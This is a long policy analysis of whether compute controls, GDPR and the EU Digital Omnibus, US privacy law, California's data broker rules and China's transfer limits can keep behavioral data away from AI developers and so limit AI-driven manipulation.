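
Compute controls are weakest on precision. A developer can use the same chips to design a drug, write software or train a chatbot to sell loans, so a limit on the chips affects all three.

The November rule is even less suited to addressing manipulation because it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and in online shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats from advanced AI, but exempts these systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat." That may be reasonable for a rule about military power, but recommender systems learn directly from what people click and buy, and companies use them to influence billions of choices. A platform that pushes "glossy" products, as in the economists' model, could be exempt.

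The November rule also hurts people who have nothing to do with Chinese AI. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold. These effects are only weeks old, and some of the orders may go ahead once licenses arrive.

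An earlier, broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule, failed politically. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system for chips and certain model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. As Morrison Foerster explains, the November 2026 rule formally removes most of it, including the export category for model weights.

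### Are delay and visibility enough?

Defenders of compute controls can accept most of this and still argue that delay is valuable, even if the controls eventually leak. The length of the delay depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with the same chips. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms multiply what a given amount of computing can do by 2.8 each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the chips it wants would need ln 10/ln 2.8, or about 2.2 years, to match what the full number could do today. Ball expects any capability to become about ten times cheaper within 12 months, partly because chips will also get cheaper, and this would shorten the delay to a year.

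In the longer run, the advantage of having more chips may shrink. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They measure the gap by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and assume that it falls according to

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

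where C is the computing power used in training. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so additional spending helps less and less. With their numbers, the gap between the two developers peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.03 after fifteen.

The formula describes how well models predict human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, because these models can acquire skills that aren't in the text. This is a serious limitation, since developers train reasoning models and agents this way. A small gap in loss might also matter a lot when models compete, such as when two campaigns' chatbots try to win over the same voter. So far, cheap models have been catching up with the best ones on a standard test when the researchers compare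 models by price, but the trend is unclear when they compare them by size.

A better reason to keep compute controls may be that they help governments see what frontier developers are doing. Ball argues that watching the few companies at the frontier gives a government a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do. Ansari likewise considers training thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Barnett and Scher go much further and propose an "off switch" that would let countries halt frontier development together, which would rely heavily on control over specialized chips. Both monitoring and halting development are easier while the most capable models need enormous data centers.

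It is too late for compute controls to give early warning of persuasion in a single conversation, because anyone can already download a model that does it fairly well. The controls could be more useful for agents that manage someone's money and messages for months. If the largest models are the first to do this well, a government that watches them would have a year or two to learn how they use what they know about people before the ability spreads.

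## Can privacy law keep behavioral data away from AI developers?

Privacy law can keep some behavioral data away from AI developers, but it mostly sets conditions that a large developer can meet. It works best on data that a company collected for another purpose, such as a bank's payment records, and on data that a model reads while it answers. It does much less to restrict data that a company collects from its own users, or what a finished model has already learned.

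The most influential privacy law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including their purchases, location and conversations with chatbots.

### Five legal tools

Five parts of the GDPR matter most for AI:

- **Lawful basis:** A company needs one of six permitted grounds to use personal data at all. The main ones here are the person's consent, a contract that requires the data, and the company's "legitimate interest".
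- **Purpose limitation:** A company may not reuse data for a purpose that is incompatible with the original one.
- **Data minimization:** A company may use only the data it needs for its purpose.
- **Right to object:** A person can tell a company to stop using her data, even if it never needed her consent.
- **Deletion:** In some circumstances, a person can make a company erase her data.

How much each tool can do depends on how the data reaches the model. The GDPR doesn't make this distinction, so the table is an inference from how the tools work.

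| Tool | Training text | Feedback | Retrieval and memory | Agents' accounts and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Purpose limitation | Strong for other companies' records, weak for chats | Weak if the stated purpose includes improving the product | Can block reuse for advertising | Can block reuse for advertising |
| Data minimization | Weak, because developers can argue that they need a lot | Could require removing users' backgrounds | Strong | Strong |
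| Right to object | Useful before training | Useful before the next update | Useful at any time | Useful at any time |
| Deletion | Reaches the dataset, barely the weights | Reaches the dataset, barely the weights | Reaches stored data | Reaches stored data |

When a woman buys a television, her bank records the payment in order to carry it out. The bank would need a new justification to pass that record to a developer as training data. If she links her account to a chatbot and asks why she is short of money, her request justifies reading the record to answer her. If an agent is arranging her refund, data minimization could limit it to the receipt and exclude her messages to her husband.

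Unlike app permissions, the GDPR also gives the husband rights over any file that a company's agent keeps on him. He can ask for a copy, object to its use and request its deletion, but he first has to find out that the file exists.

### How developers rely on legitimate interest

A developer that copies text from millions of web pages can't ask permission from everyone who appears in it. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* explains that European regulators' draft guidance effectively rules out consent for this kind of collection. Developers therefore usually claim a legitimate interest, which doesn't require anyone's permission.

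The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained the test in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer has to show three things:

1. It has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a conversational assistant.
2. It needs the data for this, and no less intrusive method would do.
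3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't override its own.

The third step depends a good deal on what people could reasonably expect. A regulator may ask whether the data was public, whether the person had any relationship with the company, and what the model might later do. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* notes that a developer with a weak case can strengthen it with extra protections, such as an unconditional opt-out from the start.

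The EDPB left individual cases to national regulators and courts. In 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. A German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on May 23, four days before the training was due to start.

The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that less intrusive methods would not work as well. In weighing the users' interests, it considered that the posts were already public, that Meta had told users about its plans, and that users could object or make their posts private. These were summary proceedings, so a full trial could still end differently. The ruling is also weak support for training on clicks, purchases or private messages, because users don't usually make those public.

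The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has been stricter about advertising. In 2023 it held that Facebook couldn't rely on legitimate interest to personalize advertisements without its users' consent. Meta therefore needs a user's consent to target advertisements based on her behavior, but on the Cologne court's view it may train a model on her public posts unless she objects. There is a reasonable case for this difference, since a personalized advertisement singles her out and training mostly doesn't. But the legal test gives little weight to the fact that training can teach a model how to influence people like her.

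The EDPB's newer *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, has the same limitation. It also covers developers that buy ready-made datasets, for example from a data broker, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* lists measures that make a developer much more likely to pass the balancing test, including filtering, opt-out tools, steps to stop a model memorizing its data, and pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes. A developer could take all of these measures and still train a model that can predict which sales pitches work.

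### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its Article 88c would have clarified when developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the proposal's safeguards included an unconditional right to object.

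The governments at first rejected the article. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they had explicitly opposed it in their latest draft. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI without the article. By September, Ireland, which was chairing the talks, had brought the idea back as Article 88bis. On October 21, the governments agreed on a negotiating position that included it, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

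According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, developers could use personal data to build and run AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, provide safeguards and respect the right to object.

Sensitive data, such as health records, could be in the training data only incidentally. A developer that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

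The campaign group noyb, led by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, is much more critical of the text. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would automatically make it lawful to use personal data "in the context of AI", including data from people who had never been an AI company's customers and chats they wrote decades ago. It calls this "digital expropriation" and says the added safeguards make no difference, because companies would have the same duties without them.

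Cornelißen and noyb disagree about whether a real balancing test would survive. In its earlier criticism of the leaked draft, noyb predicted that the balance would favor AI in almost every case (*KI*, 2026). This helps explain the disagreement, because a test can remain in the law and still rarely stop anyone. noyb could therefore be right about the practical effect even if Cornelißen is right about the text.

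The governments' version seems weaker than the Commission's on one point. The Commission proposed an unconditional right to object, while the governments refer to the GDPR's existing right, under which a person must give reasons relating to her own situation and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

A less prominent change could matter more for behavioral data. Under a new Article 25a, pseudonymized data would not count as personal data for a recipient that couldn't identify the people in it. A shop might then give a developer millions of purchase histories with codes in place of names. A model could still learn from them what makes customers buy, and the training could fall outside the GDPR.

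The governments kept stricter rules for tracking people across websites. Companies would still need consent for that, and people could refuse with one click. But the governments dropped the Commission's plan for a browser setting that would have refused tracking everywhere at once.

Supporters say the AI article would remove uncertainty. *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), a September letter signed by the Hungarian trade group IVSZ and other business and consumer organizations, argued that developers face long, costly assessments whose results may differ between countries. Irish ministers said the package would cut compliance costs and encourage innovation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

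The privacy regulators don't think AI needs its own article in the GDPR. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* points out that developers can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases. Several governments also objected. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real data and to anonymize it, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia thought the GDPR shouldn't single out one technology. The European Trade Union Committee for Education objected to training on students' and teachers' data in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

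None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position. Germany had pushed harder than any other country to loosen privacy rules, so its vote was not a vote for stricter ones. The European Parliament planned to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate a final text with the governments and the Commission.

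That date may slip. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about the package's purpose and have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the center-right European People's Party, wants a "real deregulation agenda". In early December, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split within Salla's party had paused Parliament's talks.

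If the article on AI passes, it will probably change developers' legal risk more than their practices. They already rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for training, and the Cologne court has accepted it for public posts. The article would make a successful challenge less likely, especially where the data was never public.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Congress considered broad bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither.

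About twenty states have general privacy laws. Most of these laws let people opt out of the sale of their data and of targeted advertising, but don't require companies to have a lawful basis for using data. A company can often comply by mentioning AI training in its privacy policy.

Some states have stricter privacy laws. Connecticut requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. California's definition of personal information includes information that an AI system can output. Maryland limits collection to what is reasonably necessary to provide or maintain a product the customer asked for, which is closer to the European rule on data minimization.

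At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. Its strongest remedy is an order to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled people about its use of face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.

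The FTC's 2024 case against Avast involved data closer to live behavioral data. Avast sold software that it promised would protect people from online tracking, while a subsidiary sold records of the websites those people visited. The company agreed to pay $16.5 million and to delete the records and any algorithms the subsidiary had derived from them.

Making a company delete a model takes away what it gained from the data, which a fine may not do. But the FTC's cases usually depend on a broken promise or a misleading statement, so a company that openly announces the same use of data is much safer. The FTC doesn't seem to have ordered anyone to delete a frontier model. It might hesitate to, because everyone who relied on the model would lose it, even though the data at issue could be a small part of the training data.

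### Can regulators enforce the rules?

A regulator can demand a developer's records, but it can't easily check them against the model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the EDPB acknowledges in its draft guidelines that a developer may not always know what it has collected. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they used conversations with users, but the summary won't show whether a particular person's conversations were included.

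Regulators can't reliably tell by testing a finished model whether it was trained on particular data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that methods for detecting whether particular texts were in a model's main training data barely did better than guessing in most settings. A regulator therefore depends largely on the developer's own logs or on a whistleblower.

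Even if a regulator proves that a developer used unlawful data, the data is hard to remove from trained weights. The surest method is to train the model again without it. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. This works well for a few requests, but if the data were split into 20 parts and 100 random people requested deletion, any given part would have only a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of containing none of their records, so the developer would probably have to retrain all 20 models. Splitting the data this way would also make a large language model worse.

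Other methods, known as unlearning, adjust the finished model so that it seems to have forgotten something, but the knowledge often remains in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities and found that the models still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. That share rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run.

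Lawmakers have begun to accept this limitation. A May 2026 draft of the Digital Omnibus would require developers to protect sensitive data against further use if erasing it would mean re-engineering the model, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. This could stop a chatbot from revealing someone's illness, but the model would keep anything it had learned about how ill people respond to advertisements.

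The EDPB's 2024 opinion leaves a similar gap. Regulators can impose fines, temporarily restrict the use of data or order its erasure, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains. But a developer could train a model unlawfully and then anonymize it, leaving only an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from it. If running the model then involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to its operation and that the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use.

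That makes sense for protecting people's identities, but it fails to control manipulation in the most important case. A chatbot trained on millions of private conversations might learn when people give in to pressure, yet be unable to reproduce any of those conversations. It could then stay in use, although a regulator could still fine the developer for the training.

Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $165 billion in 2024, the limit would be around $6.6 billion. Actual fines have been smaller. Meta's largest was €1.2 billion, about 1% of a year's revenue, in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of a fine that size, the expected cost would be 0.1% of its annual revenue, which it might be willing to pay for a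 better model.

A fine also does little if regulators can't enforce it. Several European regulators fined the American company Clearview AI for building a face recognition database from photos on the web. When the Dutch regulator added a €30.5 million fine in 2024, it said that Clearview didn't seem to have changed its behavior and said it was investigating whether the company's directors were personally liable. Large AI developers have European customers to lose, so an order to stop offering a product probably worries them more than a fine does.

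### The data people give to chatbots

The largest gap is first-party data, meaning data a company collects from its own users. Conversations with chatbots are probably the most revealing example. A shop's records show that a woman bought a television, while in her chat she also explains that she is worried about the cost and doesn't want to argue with her husband.

Companies have made it easy to agree to training. Until 2025 Anthropic didn't normally train on its consumers' chats. That August it asked users to choose, but the switch in the notice was already set to allow training, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without noticing it agreed. The company keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, compared with 30 days if the user refuses.

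The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent, so a setting that allows training on chats by default isn't either. A developer that uses such a setting in Europe therefore has to rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis and treat the setting as a way for users to object. The legal basis is different in America, but in both places the chats of most people who leave the setting alone end up in the training data.

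Advertising gives companies a second reason to keep the conversations. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Meta said it would exclude conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics, but people could opt out only by not using the assistant. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It matches them to the current conversation and, if the user allows personalization, to past chats.

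American state privacy laws mostly don't cover a company's use of its own chatbot conversations to target ads. OpenAI says it doesn't give conversations to advertisers, so there is no sale for users to opt out of. Most of the laws also define targeted advertising as advertising based on what people do on other companies' sites and apps, which excludes ads based on a company's own chats.

European law seems to have made more difference. When Meta introduced the change, it excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, presumably because of their privacy rules. The Digital Omnibus could weaken that protection, since Article 88bis covers operating an AI system as well as training it. Schrems expects companies to use it for any project with "some 'AI' component". If he is right, a company might argue that an AI system that picks advertisements no longer needs consent. The governments' text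 may not go that far, and the courts would probably have to decide.

The same text is stricter about chats than about other data in one respect. IVSZ complains in its letter that the text's exception for incidental sensitive data excludes anything users give a model in deployment, even though a company can't control what people type. A developer would need another legal ground, such as explicit consent, to train on a conversation about someone's depression. The quarrel over the television probably wouldn't get this protection, although it might be just as useful to a manipulator.

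Clearer consent wouldn't keep behavioral data away from AI developers, because many people would agree to training in exchange for a better or cheaper chatbot. The model could then apply what it learned from them to people who refused. A stricter rule could forbid certain uses even if the user consents. A developer has to process a user's message to answer it, but doesn't need to train its next model on the message or use it to choose an advertisement.

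Maryland's law comes closest to this, though a developer could argue that training is part of "maintaining" the chatbot. Even a complete ban on both uses would still let the company process her messages during the conversation. The persuasion experiments suggest that what people type gives a model much of the information a profile would.

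## Does regulating data brokers stop behavioral data from being sold to AI developers?

Regulation hasn't stopped data brokers from selling behavioral data to AI developers, and most of it isn't designed to. California probably has the strictest broker law in the United States, but a broker there can sell to an AI developer as long as it reports the sale to the state. The law does give people an easy way to make brokers delete their records, which about 1.4% of Californians had used by October 2026.

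### How brokers get data and sell it

A company is a data broker if it buys customer profiles from shops, combines them with records from many other sources and sells the combined data, as Rijo explains in *Explaining data broker* (2026). A shop that keeps profiles of its own customers isn't one.

Brokers also get data from public records and from code in websites and apps. Suppose the woman who bought a television has a free weather app. The app's developer may have included a broker's code that reports where her phone goes. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory from California's privacy regulator, describes a fictional broker of this kind. It sells shops the names and contact details of people who were within 500 feet of them. It also sells data to a startup building a chatbot.

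Real cases look similar. In 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate, alleging that it and its subsidiaries had paid app developers to include code that recorded people's driving. According to the complaint, the companies then licensed personal data from the same developers to identify the drivers, and used the results for insurance. *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage* (Francis, 2026) also describes a California case against General Motors, which allegedly sold names, locations and driving data to brokers. General Motors settled in May 2026 for a record $12.75 million.

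To build a profile, a broker needs something that identifies the same person in different files, such as a phone number, an email address or a phone's advertising ID. It can then add guesses, such as what the person is likely to buy, and turn them into a score. The brokers that bought General Motors' data made risk scores for insurers, and some drivers lost their insurance or paid more for it. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King et al., 2026) reports that a broker may offer more than 10,000 types of data, sometimes very cheaply. A week of data on visits to a Planned Parenthood clinic cost $160.

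### California's Delete Act

The Delete Act of 2023 requires a company to register with CalPrivacy every January if, in the previous year, it sold data about people it has no direct relationship with. A company with its own customers still counts as a broker for data it collected about them elsewhere, such as on other companies' websites.

The law also created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered broker. It opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on August 1. It works like this:

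1. The resident enters her name, email address and phone number. She can add other identifiers, such as her phone's advertising ID.
2. DROP hashes these, which means that it turns each one into a scrambled code.
3. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the codes, scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
4. Within 45 days of receiving a request, the broker deletes what it has on her, including its guesses, unless an exemption applies.

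If a broker gets a person's data again after deleting it, it must delete the data again in the next cycle, and it may not sell new data about her, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. This makes DROP better suited to live data than an ordinary deletion right, which removes existing records but lets the broker keep collecting and selling new ones.

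CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 people had signed up for DROP, California's data deletion platform, by early October. For 99% of them, at least one broker had deleted their data, and for 70%, at least 100 brokers had. By contrast, 145 of about 570 registered brokers received no deletion requests in 2024, and another 130 received fewer than 100, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

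But California has about 39 million people, and DROP has signed up only one or two in every hundred. The state spent $7.9 million on publicity, or about $14 for each person who signed up, some of whom would have done so anyway. DROP may protect the people who signed up quite well from anyone who wants to buy their profiles, but it will hardly affect what a model can learn about Californians in general. In the earlier example of correlated data, when 90 of 100 strangers stopped sharing, the amount they revealed about a person fell by only about a fifth.

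The exemptions also let brokers keep information from public records and information that people gave them directly. California's definition of personal information excludes deidentified data, which no longer points to a particular person, so a developer could still buy purchase histories without names. The EU's proposed rule on pseudonymized data leaves the same gap.

### What 32 disclosures can show

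Since 2026, brokers have had to disclose at registration whether they shared or sold data to a generative AI developer in the past year. Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 32 that said they had, about 6% of those registered at the time.

Brokers only have to answer the question yes or no, so their answers don't show who bought the data, what it contained, how much there was or what the buyer did with it. *Senate Bill No. 361* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a generative AI system. That includes OpenAI, but presumably also a real estate agency that has fine-tuned an open-weight model. It also includes Google and Meta, which might buy data for their advertising businesses. A broker that sold one of them a mailing list would have to answer yes even if the buyer never fed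 the list to a model.

For these reasons, 32 may overstate how many brokers supply data for AI models. It may also be too low, because it leaves out brokers that never registered and sales that reached a developer through another company. Some answers are also wrong; in June 2026, CalPrivacy fined three companies for incorrectly reporting that they had sold or shared data with foreign actors, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* (2026). The number of sellers is also a poor measure of the size of the trade, since one broker could supply hundreds of developers.

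The disclosures are good evidence that some brokers sell data to AI developers, but they reveal little else. Stanford HAI notes that little is known about how developers might use the data and that no rule requires them to explain. The disclosures would be more useful if brokers had to report the buyer's name, the type of data, and whether the buyer wanted it for training or for a model to look up while answering.

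From January 2027, Vermont will require anyone buying data from a broker there to identify themselves, state their purpose and promise not to use the data for anything else. The broker must check the buyer's identity and refuse the sale if it has reasonable grounds to expect the buyer to break that promise. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed similar rules for sellers of AI training data, but they also wanted sellers to tell the government who was buying.

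### Do brokers obey?

Many brokers didn't follow the rules in the years before DROP. Gueorguieva and colleagues read the privacy policies of all 522 brokers on California's 2025 register in June 2025, and again 45 days after a July 1 deadline for brokers to publish how many privacy requests they had received. By the second review, only 9% had published everything the law required, and 45% had published no figures.

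The researchers then examined how 250 of the brokers handled requests. They drew 50 from those that had published nothing, ranked the rest by number of requests and drew 50 from each quarter, then weighted the results to represent all 522. They found that 43% made it impossible for people to exercise all six of their privacy rights, 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it, and one broker made people solve eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

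The 43% figure overstates the problem of keeping data from AI developers, because the rights that matter most here are deletion and stopping sales, which 88% and 84% of brokers offered. Brokers that published figures also reported granting more than 80% of these requests. However, those figures may not be reliable. The researchers checked 457 brokers and found that only 27 had published figures that exactly matched what they had told the state.

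Brokers face no fine for failing to publish their figures, which probably explains much of the noncompliance. Ignoring a DROP request carries a fine of $200 per request per day, so brokers may comply with DROP more often than the audit suggests. But the audit covered only companies that had chosen to register. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* found more than 750 brokers across several states' registries, and hundreds appeared to be missing from at least one. States define brokers differently, so some of these may not have had to register in every state.

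CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists six Delete Act penalties between January and September 2026. The amounts come from Frankfurt Kurnit and from Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments*:

| Company | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| LocateSmarter | $116,490 | Not registering, and demanding part of people's Social Security numbers before they could opt out |
| Cybba | $52,400 | Registering late |
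| SalesIntel | $36,400 | Registering late |
| WINR Data | $12,200 | Misreporting sales to foreign actors |
| Clarivate | $10,800 | Misreporting sales to foreign actors |
| Decision Resources | $10,800 | Misreporting sales to foreign actors |

These fines total $239,090, or about $40,000 each. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a forecast that the industry will be worth $462 billion by 2031, about a million dollars for every 50 cents of these fines, though the forecast covers far more than one state and one year. A fairer comparison is with the income of brokers that had published no request figures. The researchers found business records for some of them, and their average annual income was about $94 million. A $40,000 fine is less than four hours of that income, although a few large companies may pull the average up.

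A broker that had data on all 550,000 people and ignored their DROP requests, deleting none of it, would owe $110 million a day in fines. The head of CalPrivacy warned of penalties "potentially in the billions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Data Broker Fines Coming, CalPrivacy Warns* (2025). But none of the six penalties was for ignoring a DROP request, and brokers' first independent audits aren't due until 2028. It is too early to say whether CalPrivacy will impose a fine on that scale.

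### Federal rules and other states

Federal agencies have done less. In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed bringing brokers explicitly under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers reports that companies use to decide who gets credit, insurance or a job. The law allows sales of these reports only for certain purposes, and training an AI model isn't one of them, so the rule might have blocked some sales to developers. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

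The FTC has taken action against five companies that sold location data: Kochava, X-Mode, InMarket, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. All five settled and accepted limits on selling data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and religious buildings. Kochava did not settle until May 2026 and got less strict limits. It can still sell such data if it has a direct relationship with the person, the person consents, and the data is used to provide something the person asked for.

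The settlements bind only these five companies, and they mostly don't restrict data about ordinary trips. The FTC 
treats a woman's visits to church as sensitive but not her visit to an electronics shop, though the shop visit might be more useful to someone trying to sell her a loan.

Congress has restricted data brokers' sales to foreign adversaries but not to American AI developers. In April 2026, House Republicans proposed a privacy bill that would override state privacy laws and, depending on its wording, might end DROP.

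Some states ban the sale of certain data. Maryland banned the sale of sensitive data in 2024, and Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut have since banned the sale of precise location data. A ban applies to all buyers, including AI developers, and protects people who have never heard of data brokers. It seems a much better way than registration to keep location data from developers. Regulators may still struggle to enforce a ban. New Jersey banned brokers from selling sensitive data in a law that took effect in June 2026, but businesses complained that the law was unclear. The state then said it would take those complaints into account when enforcing the ban, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

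### Broker rules on the five tests

Broker regulation works reasonably well for detecting sales, because a sale leaves a contract and a payment, which an auditor can check more easily than a model's weights. A broker can also refuse a buyer, and a California resident can use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to ask brokers to delete her data. DROP helps less if her bank or a shop she uses has the same record and sells it directly, because a company that sells data on its own customers usually doesn't count as a broker.

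The number of brokers seriously weakens a ban on sales to AI developers. California has more than 650 registered brokers, and about 110 have reported collecting precise locations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026). If each of those 110 independently had a 95% chance of obeying the ban, the chance that all of them would obey is 0.95^110, or about 0.4%. The risk to any one person is smaller because not every broker has her data, but a developer could still get it from a single broker that has it and disobeys.

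Broker rules do very little once a model has been trained. The Delete Act requires a broker to pass a deletion request on to its contractors, but not to customers that have already bought a copy of the data, and it doesn't require anyone to retrain a model. The act could do more about profiles that a model looks up while it answers, because the broker has to remove them from what it sells. But removal can take up to 90 days after the request, and the model may already have used a record of the person's recent purchases by then.

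It's also unclear how much broker rules reduce manipulation. A broker's profile resembles the short profiles in the persuasion experiments, which made political messages only about 0.4 percentage points more persuasive. But spending records might help a model much more in influencing financial decisions. The rules can also hinder harmless uses of the data, such as fraud checks.

### Who needs a broker?

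The companies that build frontier models may have little use for data brokers. They can learn from their own users' chats, and several also run search engines, social networks or shops. If a user links her bank account to ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't need a broker's estimate of her income. Developers reveal too little about their training data for outsiders to check how much they rely on brokers, and Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data Are Not Following California’s Strict* (2026) calls brokers' influence on AI development unclear. But if developers do have little use for brokers, even a complete ban on broker sales would hardly change the information the most capable models have about people.

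The case for regulating brokers is stronger for smaller developers. A startup with no users has no chats or clicks of its own, so it may have to buy data to fine-tune an open-weight model or to give a sales agent information about customers. CalPrivacy's fictional chatbot startup is in this position.

Influence operations might instead need brokers to find people. A group of Catholics in Colorado bought location data from mobile apps to track clergy they suspected of being gay, and a priest was outed in 2021 as a result. They didn't need AI to do this, but with a language model, a similar group could write to thousands of people individually and keep each conversation going for weeks. The political experiments suggest that personal data wouldn't make the group's arguments much better. It would mainly help the group decide whom to contact, how and when. Brokers already sell phone numbers,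 email addresses and lists of people who have been near a particular place.

Nobody seems to have documented an influence operation that used broker data with a language model, so this remains a conjecture. If it happens, DROP will protect only the targets who signed up beforehand. Vermont's rule could do more, because the operation would have to give the broker a convincing false identity as well as a false purpose. Brokers elsewhere may not ask for either.

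## Do data localization and export limits on data restrict what AI systems learn?

Data localization and export limits mostly restrict who can learn from a country's data, and hardly restrict developers inside that country. They can make it harder for a hostile government to get records about particular people, which is the purpose of the American rules. But a developer can usually train a model on data that must stay in the country and then sell the model abroad.

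People often confuse three policies. A localization law makes companies store or process data inside the country. A transfer limit stops them from sending or selling it to certain countries or buyers. Training in place lets outsiders train a model on data without taking a copy. Under a pure localization law, the television buyer's bank would have to keep its record of her payment in the country, but it could also send a copy to a developer abroad. Under a pure transfer limit, the bank could store the record in Ireland but not sell it to a company in Beijing. With training in place, the developer would have to bring its model to the bank.

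### China's storage and transfer rules

China requires some data to be stored locally and also limits transfers abroad. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes operators of critical infrastructure, such as large banks and telecom companies, store personal information and "important data" in mainland China. Important data is roughly anything that could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extended the storage requirement to any company that handles more personal information than a threshold set by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

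The regulator's 2024 rules on cross-border data decide what an ordinary company must do before sending data abroad. They count the people whose data it has sent since January 1 of that year:

- **Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive:** The company needs no special procedure.
- **100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000:** The company needs a standard contract with the recipient or a certificate.
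- **More people than that, or any important data:** The company needs to pass a government security assessment.

Data on a person's movements and financial accounts counts as sensitive. China's regulator also treats data on a Chinese server as transferred if someone abroad can read it, so the rules cover a foreign model that looks up a Chinese customer's records while it answers. The rules exempt data needed for emergencies, for managing staff, or for carrying out a customer's order, such as a hotel booking or a purchase from a foreign shop.

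The authorities enforce these rules. In September 2025 they announced that they had penalized Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' data to its headquarters in France without following any of the required procedures.

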